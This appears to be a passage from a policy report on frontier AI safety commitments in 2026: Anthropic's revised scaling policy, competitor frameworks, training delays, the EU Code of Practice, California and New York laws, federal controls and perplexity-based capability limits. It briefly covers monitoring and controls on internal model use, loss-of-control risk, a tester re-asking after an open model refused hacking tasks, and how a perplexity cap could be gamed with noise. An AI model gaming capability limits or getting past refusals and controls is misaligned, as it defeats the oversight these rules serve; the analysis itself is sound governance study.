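| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
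| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

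The table leaves out the likely case where several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot show that all its competitors are safe, so it has no duty to delay. A model that could help create a novel biological weapon doesn't trigger either duty to delay unless it can also automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

Anthropic also benefits from doubt under Appendix A. It has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies' plans and protections, which those companies mostly keep secret. Under the 2025 policy, unresolved doubt about a model meant stronger safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

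The first situation became a real possibility in November 2026. METR had reviewed Anthropic's August report using a private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

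On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations rather than its current models. People could therefore dispute whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, but Appendix A also covers a model that the company will imminently develop. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report within weeks on where the company stood under its policy.

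Even if Anthropic has such a model, it also needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have that evidence.

### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework kept a stricter default, which required the company to halt further development of Critical models until it had specified what protection would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

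The same framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions prevent it from acting on a rumour or quietly dropping a requirement. But the last condition is weak if the other developer has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the others.

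At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide whether the company has dealt with the risks of a model that has reached a threshold. The company's framework doesn't need a separate exception for careless competitors, because its test for adequate security already allows protection that matches what others apply to similar models.

| Framework | If safeguards are missing | Effect of careless competitors |
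|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Do not train or deploy | Anthropic may lower its requirements |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Delay only in the stated cases | The duty to delay usually lapses |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Do not release, or halt development at Critical | OpenAI may lower its requirements under published conditions |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Hold back until the company judges protection adequate | Matching them may count as adequate |

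All three companies can therefore proceed with weaker protection when a competitor does. OpenAI's rule is the easiest for outsiders to check because the company has to announce when it uses the exception. Readers of Anthropic's Risk Reports may learn much more about its reasons, but Anthropic can continue without invoking an exception.

### Why a developer might not want to stop alone

Anthropic based its change on a collective-action problem, in which each party has good reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off. The danger to society depends on every developer's models. If one developer stops to build safeguards and the others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. Anthropic argued that the developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company wrote in April 2026 that this had not yet happened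 but was likely enough to plan for.

Anthropic gave three further reasons when it released version 3. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed thresholds, so the company could not make a convincing public case for others to stop too. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And the company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements, such as SL5, on its own. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

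A company could easily accept a short pause and still refuse a long one. Suppose it is three months ahead of its nearest competitor. A six-week pause would use up about half its lead, while a 22-month pause, the shorter estimate for building SL5 protection, would leave it about 19 months behind.

But falling behind does not in itself make the world less safe. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 5 percent chance, independently of each other. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9 percent. If the careful developer stops, it falls to 5 percent. Continuing makes the world safer only if the careful developer's research, example or political influence reduces the careless one's risk to less than about 3.1 percent.

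The argument therefore depends on how much influence the careful developer has. Anthropic has some evidence of its influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and other companies adopted filters against biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this dynamic a "Race to the Top". He says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then became more interested in the practice.

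But influence can also increase the danger. Amodei accepts that Anthropic's lead gives it more influence and also speeds up the field. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while its safety practices remain inadequate. In the example, if pressure from the careful developer led the careless one to cut corners and raised its risk to 7 percent, the total would be 8.9 percent, and stopping would be much safer.

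### The case against a conditional promise

Some of the anger about version 3 came from people who had relied on the old promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Karnofsky had already written in the post that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have got a different impression. The warning shows that Anthropic had not promised to stop under all circumstances, but it does not excuse employees who described the promise as firmer than it was.

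Critics had already accused Anthropic of dropping a commitment before it applied. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the next safety level before it trained models that needed the current one. It withdrew this promise in March 2025, two months before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. A journalist writing on the Substack Obsolete charged that Anthropic had released a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had committed to. Anthropic thought that thresholds did not group neatly into levels and promised instead to reconsider them all at each upgrade. That is a fair reason to change the method, but it doesn't explain the timing.

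*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, argues that the promise to pause was the only one that truly bound the company. It notes that Anthropic dropped this promise before its valuation passed OpenAI's and before it filed to sell shares. The timing doesn't prove that money was the reason, but it does show how expensive a binding promise would have become.

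A more basic problem with a conditional rule is that it can lapse when it matters most, which is when competitors are close behind and stopping would do the company the most harm. A promise that lapses then restrains the company mainly when it has time to spare. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes its own description of an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if every competitor did the same: "a pledge that never has to be kept". That description is a little too harsh for Appendix A, because a company with a clear lead would have to give up some of that lead. But it fits the duty to match careful competitors, because one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from that duty.

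Williams and Freund came to a mixed view. They first reacted rather negatively, because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that pauses sends a believable signal that the danger is serious, and might persuade others to act. If it instead publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway, few people will react as strongly. They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent.

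On closer study they became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They preferred an openly stated limit to a promise the company would break or an exception that would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. No other developer regularly explained why it was going ahead, including with models it used only internally. And Anthropic had not weakened its existing safeguards. They still wanted it to promise more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models, and to campaign harder for regulation. They concluded that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

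Under Version 3, Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, so the temptation that worried them remains. Anthropic now needs approval from the board and the Trust to rely heavily on that argument, which is better than letting two executives decide alone.

Anthropic's announcement of 10 November supports both sides. The company lacked the minimum security against states that its 2025 policy required for such an acceleration, so under the old rule the finding would probably have forced it to stop training the models in question or invoke its exception. A company facing that choice has a strong reason not to announce that it has met a threshold. Removing the duty to stop may have made it easier to announce the finding, but it also greatly reduced the announcement's consequences.

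### What companies held back in 2026

According to Tech Trenches, Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Selected organisations had been using a version since April. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, in June.

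OpenAI's slowdown in August, partly over Astra, had affected training and internal tests as well. On 30 November, Amodei described three separate holds at Anthropic:

| What Anthropic held back | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | From November to at least January 2027 |
| General release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until the filters improve |
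| Full internal use of one frontier model | To test the model further and strengthen monitoring and controls | While that work continued |

Press accounts often merge these holds. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by describing a six-week pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model, but the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a model that does not yet exist. The article also quotes Amodei's description of the other two holds. The distinction matters because Anthropic could fix its filters and release a finished model in December without starting to train the next one, or start training the next one without fixing its filters and releasing the finished one.

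The three holds follow the division that METR proposed in 2023, in which each missing safeguard delays the activity it is meant to make safe. Weak protection for the weights delayed training, weak filters delayed release, and weak monitoring limited use by staff. Anthropic presented the holds as voluntary and did not claim that Appendix A required them. Although the company had dropped its general duty to stop, it still delayed its work in all three ways within a year. A critic can fairly object that it also chose how long each delay would last.

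WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay to pretraining, and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are close together and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's models were also improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of lost progress would equal about 12 weeks at the earlier pace. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues, so the real loss should be smaller.

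Anthropic used the time partly to change where it trains and runs its models. It now requires highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods as well as its weights. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dozens of employees had already moved to safety work, and the company began moving over 100 more.

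Six weeks is long enough to move work to existing clusters, remove unnecessary access and fix known flaws, but far too short to build shielded data centres or get chips with new security features. The delay may therefore protect the next model better against criminals and careless mistakes, but it cannot by itself bring Anthropic up to its own recommended standard for defending against states.

Anthropic is also testing a shorter, repeated delay. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety and security research. The delay gives people some time to study the model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one, and is a trial of the longer waiting period that Amodei wants lawmakers to require.

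### Whether outsiders can check a delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay to pretraining. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training begins. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. The company could have announced a delay it needed anyway for technical reasons, or set an early date it never expected to meet.

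There is some evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors in its filing to sell shares that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The filing is weaker evidence of how far the date moved and whether the improvements justified resuming.

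The cost of the delay is also hard to judge. Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of whether investors expected the delay to hurt the company. WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, but an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, before its shares began trading, and a postponed training run would affect sales only later.

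Amodei's promise to stop altogether is even harder to check. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. TheZvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognise that point and act on it. The founders made a milder promise to investors. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, they accepted that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI's abilities, especially when AI itself was driving that growth. Neither statement specifies a test result that would oblige the company to slow down.

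Outside evaluators could confirm a delay without making the company's secrets public. Anthropic has given people from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access that it describes as similar to an employee's. TheZvi thinks the access has fallen short of that description because companies want to protect their intellectual property. When METR reviewed the August report, Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material.

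An evaluator can confirm a delay only if it knows the plan beforehand. Before the next training run, Anthropic could give METR the intended start date and the security and alignment conditions it wants to meet. METR could then report whether the company waited and whether it met those conditions, without revealing the technical details.

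## Laws and joint limits that adopt the scheme

An outside evaluator can report that a company broke its promise to delay a model, but only a government can fine the company or order the model off the market. The European Union and California have written parts of the if-then scheme into binding rules, and New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has held back particular models without publishing the standards it applies. None of these governments has published a rule tying a dangerous capability to a numbered security level.

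### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society. The requirement covers any company that has used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model deployed in the EU, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and can grant waivers.

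The Act states these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a guide to meeting them, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

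The Code contains every part of the if-then rule. Its thresholds are "systemic risk tiers", which each developer defines for four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the current model has reached. The developer also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. That estimate could give a company time to build protections that take long to develop.

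Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin, since tests may miss some of the model's abilities and users may get around its safeguards. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and must add safeguards and reassess it before proceeding.

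The Code's rule on proceeding is stricter in one respect than the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can all accept weaker protection when a competitor is careless, but the Code's rule has no such exception. However, each developer writes its own definition of acceptable risk. It could try to account for competitors in that definition by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from theirs, though it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

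Under the Code, developers must build safeguards on use that withstand jailbreaks and attempts to train them away, taking into account how they release the model. The Code does not set a pass mark or ban open release.

### The attackers the Code names

For security, each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protection should stop. The goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats", plus any other attackers the developer expects. The Code defines a non-state external threat in almost the same terms as an outside attacker in RAND's OC3 class, such as a crime syndicate, but changes the $1 million budget to €1 million. With insiders included, the goal must therefore cover roughly the same attackers as SL3, although the commitment doesn't refer to SL3.

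An earlier version from March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, referred to RAND explicitly. It required companies to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". Companies that could foresee OC4 attacks, the class that covers standard operations by leading states, also had to research and implement stricter measures in line with SL4. For example, a developer would need SL4 security before its model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state. The draft noted that such security did not yet exist.

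The final text, published in July 2025, mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a developer might compare its measures with. Dropping the levels changed little in the requirements for criminals and insiders, because the definition keeps the OC3 description. It weakened the requirements for states more, because a developer has to plan for states only if it counts them among the attackers it expects, and the text doesn't specify how determined a state operation the developer must withstand.

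The final Code is stricter about individual controls than the third draft, which offered them only as illustrations. Signatories must now implement a list of controls or show that an alternative achieves the same purpose. The list includes a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, limits on the rate of output, background checks, and even periodic integrity tests for staff, which RAND introduced only at SL4. But the Code gives few numbers. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 20 people to copy the weights, while under the Code companies are to limit how many people have the less restricted kinds of access but choose the number themselves.

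The second draft also required risk tiers on a scale common to all signatories, which would have provided a way to compare companies. The third draft removed this requirement because it conflicted with letting each company define its own tiers. Because RAND's levels are gone as well, the AI Office has to compare security goals that companies write in their own terms.

Anthropic signed the Code, which requires its Security Goal to include insiders, but its ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. The two are compatible if Anthropic has given the AI Office a broader goal than ASL-3, or if the AI Office accepts that protection against less sophisticated insiders is enough, but the public cannot tell which is the case.

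The Code's security commitment also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one freely downloadable model. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The exemption could still cause problems if a private model were weaker than an open one in most areas but better at, say, biology, because the Code does not explain how to compare them.

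### Enforcement in the EU

Companies had a year to adjust before the Commission could punish them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, but that delay does not affect these powers.

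The AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent developers formal questions about the safety and security of their models, independent testing, and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but a commissioner reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the world's most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

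The Code also requires signatories to keep the AI Office regularly informed. They must send it a report on each model, normally by the time they put the model on the market, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and what would change their minds. They can withhold parts of the report from the office only on the basis of national security laws. For their most capable models, they generally update the report at least every six months. If someone steals a model's weights, signatories have five days to report the theft.

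The Commission's strongest power is over access to the European market. The threat of losing that access is serious for a company that wants to sell there, but it is less useful against the danger of a model that an American company only uses internally. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. The Code's commitments, however, cover a model's whole life, including development, so signatories have accepted a broader duty than the Act's definition alone suggests.

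### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state Attorney General enforces it.

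The central section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires each framework to describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and what safeguards it applies when assessments show a danger. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". The law therefore requires developers to address insiders, but does not name a security level or specify how capable an insider they should stop.

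A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. If a developer's framework promised SL3 and its security fell short, the Attorney General could act on both the broken promise and any misleading claim to have kept it. A $1 million penalty is small for these companies, at 0.2 percent of $500 million in revenue and 0.005 percent of $20 billion.

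SB 53 makes a good framework more valuable but does little to improve a bad one. It does not require a developer to promise much, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A commitment to delay a dangerous model would be enforceable if it were in the framework, but this also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave it out. Companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague, since it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

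The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. But according to Kodama and Chen's summary, unauthorised access to weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a criminal group stole a dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading until someone was hurt. The EU's five-day rule for stolen weights is better suited to the problem, because the authorities learn of the theft while they might still prevent the harm.

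### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to a direct ban. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). An early State Senate text also called for security against misuse "including by sophisticated actors".

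Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on amendments with legislators, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the law into line with California's. Legislators repealed the original article and replaced it with one whose main duties concern disclosure. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

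The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework with almost the same contents as California's, but in more detail. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so theft without such harm is not covered. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and the department has broad authority to write further rules.

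New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes a useful version of marginal risk. The definition covers a model's material contribution to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same broad kind. A developer therefore can't dismiss its model's help with a weapon on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives the same help. The exclusion works much like the fixed baselines in some company frameworks.

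| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Developer defines measurable tiers for four risks | Developer describes its own | Developer describes its own in detail |
| Security for weights | Protection against insiders and RAND's OC3 outsiders, with a list of controls | Developer describes its practices | Developer describes its practices in detail |
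| Safeguards on use | Must withstand jailbreaks and retraining | Developer describes them | Developer describes them in detail |
| Decision to proceed | Only if the developer finds the risk acceptable | Developer reviews its safeguards first | Developer reviews its safeguards first |
| Stopping a release | Commission can restrict access to the EU market | Penalties for breaking the framework, but no ban on unsafe releases | Main disclosure duties omit the 2025 ban |
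| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force since January | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Congress may extend this approach. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a frontier AI framework in the same words as New York's law.

### Federal practice in the United States

Unlike the state laws, federal action has kept finished models from customers. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

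Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. No law requires developers to get permission before selling a model, but they now know that the government may see it early and can force it off the market afterwards. Losing a model for 19 days, once customers have begun to rely on it, is expensive and embarrassing, so a sensible company would get the government's approval first.

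The federal system has power, but few of its rules are public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the administration would not disclose how its framework works. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats similar models alike, and a company that doesn't know the threshold cannot prepare the matching safeguards. Officials may have good reasons to keep some tests secret, and may tell developers privately what they want.

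On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The two-page document sets out four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

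Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no capability threshold, security level or duty to delay a model. The accord would help outsiders find out whether a company follows its rules, but each company would still choose its own rules. It is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding and the text says lawmakers might eventually make it law. It includes Meta, which stayed out of the EU Code.

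### Proposals to stop or pace development

In late November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would add the missing power to stop a model. He listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and "pacing the frontier". The last would have a government enforce the original if-then commitment by letting authorities block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its capability.

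Such a law would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to stop, which was that a company that stops alone only falls behind. If every American developer had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind another by meeting it, but foreign developers could still continue. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls, and has welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

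To block a model, officials need a standard for which safeguards match its capabilities. The proposal leaves this difficult question to lawmakers. Officials could adopt RAND's levels, as the EU's third draft did, or let each company propose its own safeguards and reject inadequate ones. Either way, they would depend on the capability tests described earlier, whose results are often hard to interpret. Blocking training is harder still, because officials would have to act on a forecast of what a model will be able to do.

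OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

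For the yardstick, they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new token, assigns a probability to every possible next one. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

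Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token passage. Its perplexity is 4, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

The measure has some advantages. A developer can calculate it repeatedly during training with little effort, without building a new test for each danger, and can tell before training ends that a model is approaching a limit.

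On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The objections to a perplexity limit are strong and related. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting text, so it can make a model much better at long tasks, such as breaking into a network, without lowering its perplexity. A developer near the limit would therefore have a reason to stop improving the model's predictions and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead.

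A developer could game the measure simply by adding noise to its model's predictions. If it mixed them half and half with random guesses, the probability of each correct token would fall by about half and the perplexity would nearly double. But the most likely token would stay the same, so the model could still do almost everything it did before. An auditor with full access would catch this trick, though perhaps not subtler ones.

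Perplexity also can't replace matching safeguards to capabilities. Two models with the same score might differ greatly in their knowledge of biology or skill at hacking, so developers can't tell from the score alone whether they need better filters, SL4 security or both. They might still be able to use it to decide when to run more specific tests.

### Lessons from other regulated industries

Governments have long required private companies to protect dangerous things from theft and sabotage. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and also drew on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The bodies that set up the seven systems had concluded that the market alone would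 not produce enough security.

Mitch and colleagues found that a working system needs four elements: an institution with authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. When one is weak, fewer companies comply and more security gaps remain. They also recommend fitting the requirements to each company's risk and resources, and consulting the companies affected.

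They compared four ways to apply these lessons to AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Standards for developers that want to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
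| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured results. In their view, only the first approach has the authority to set and enforce requirements that could protect models against states. A voluntary standard has to be mild enough for companies to accept. The first approach would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department.

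The EU comes closest to having all four elements. The AI Office is the responsible institution, and the EU can enforce its rules with fines and market restrictions. Its security requirements are reasonably concrete about protecting against criminals and insiders but vague about attacks by nation-states. California has officials who can enforce the law, but each company largely writes its own requirements. From January, New York will have a specialised office that can make the requirements more specific. At the federal level, the Commerce Department has shown that it can enforce a decision, but the public cannot see what it requires.

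Verification of security is the weakest part of all these laws and limits. The EU Code normally requires independent experts to test what a model can do, but it calls for outside validation of a company's security only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A large developer with a good security team can therefore mostly judge its own defences. Under the strictest approach in the RAND study, government inspectors would visit developers in person and government hackers would try to break in. The break-in attempts would give regulators direct evidence of which attackers a developer can stop, rather than just the developer's stated aims.

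## Objections to holding models back at a threshold

Laws and inspectors can make a developer guard its weights and delay a release. These measures achieve much less if people can get the same capability elsewhere a few months later, or if the harm happens before anyone considers a release. Some critics accept that holding models back would work but think its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Others doubt that developers have made promises specific enough to keep.

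### Capability that spreads without theft

No one needs to steal a model if another company publishes one that is just as good. Epoch AI, a research firm, put the average gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone may download, at four months since January 2026 on its broad index of ability. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a December analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who found that open models usually trailed by two to six months when they came out. One open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after that model's release.

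These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

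Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the simulated networks had no staff defending them, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. AISI also could not predict whether open models would match the large jump closed models had made in April.

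Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that the open model Kimi K3 fills about 1.56 terabytes and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip is much weaker. Needing so many chips is a real obstacle for an amateur but a small one for a crime syndicate, which can rent them.

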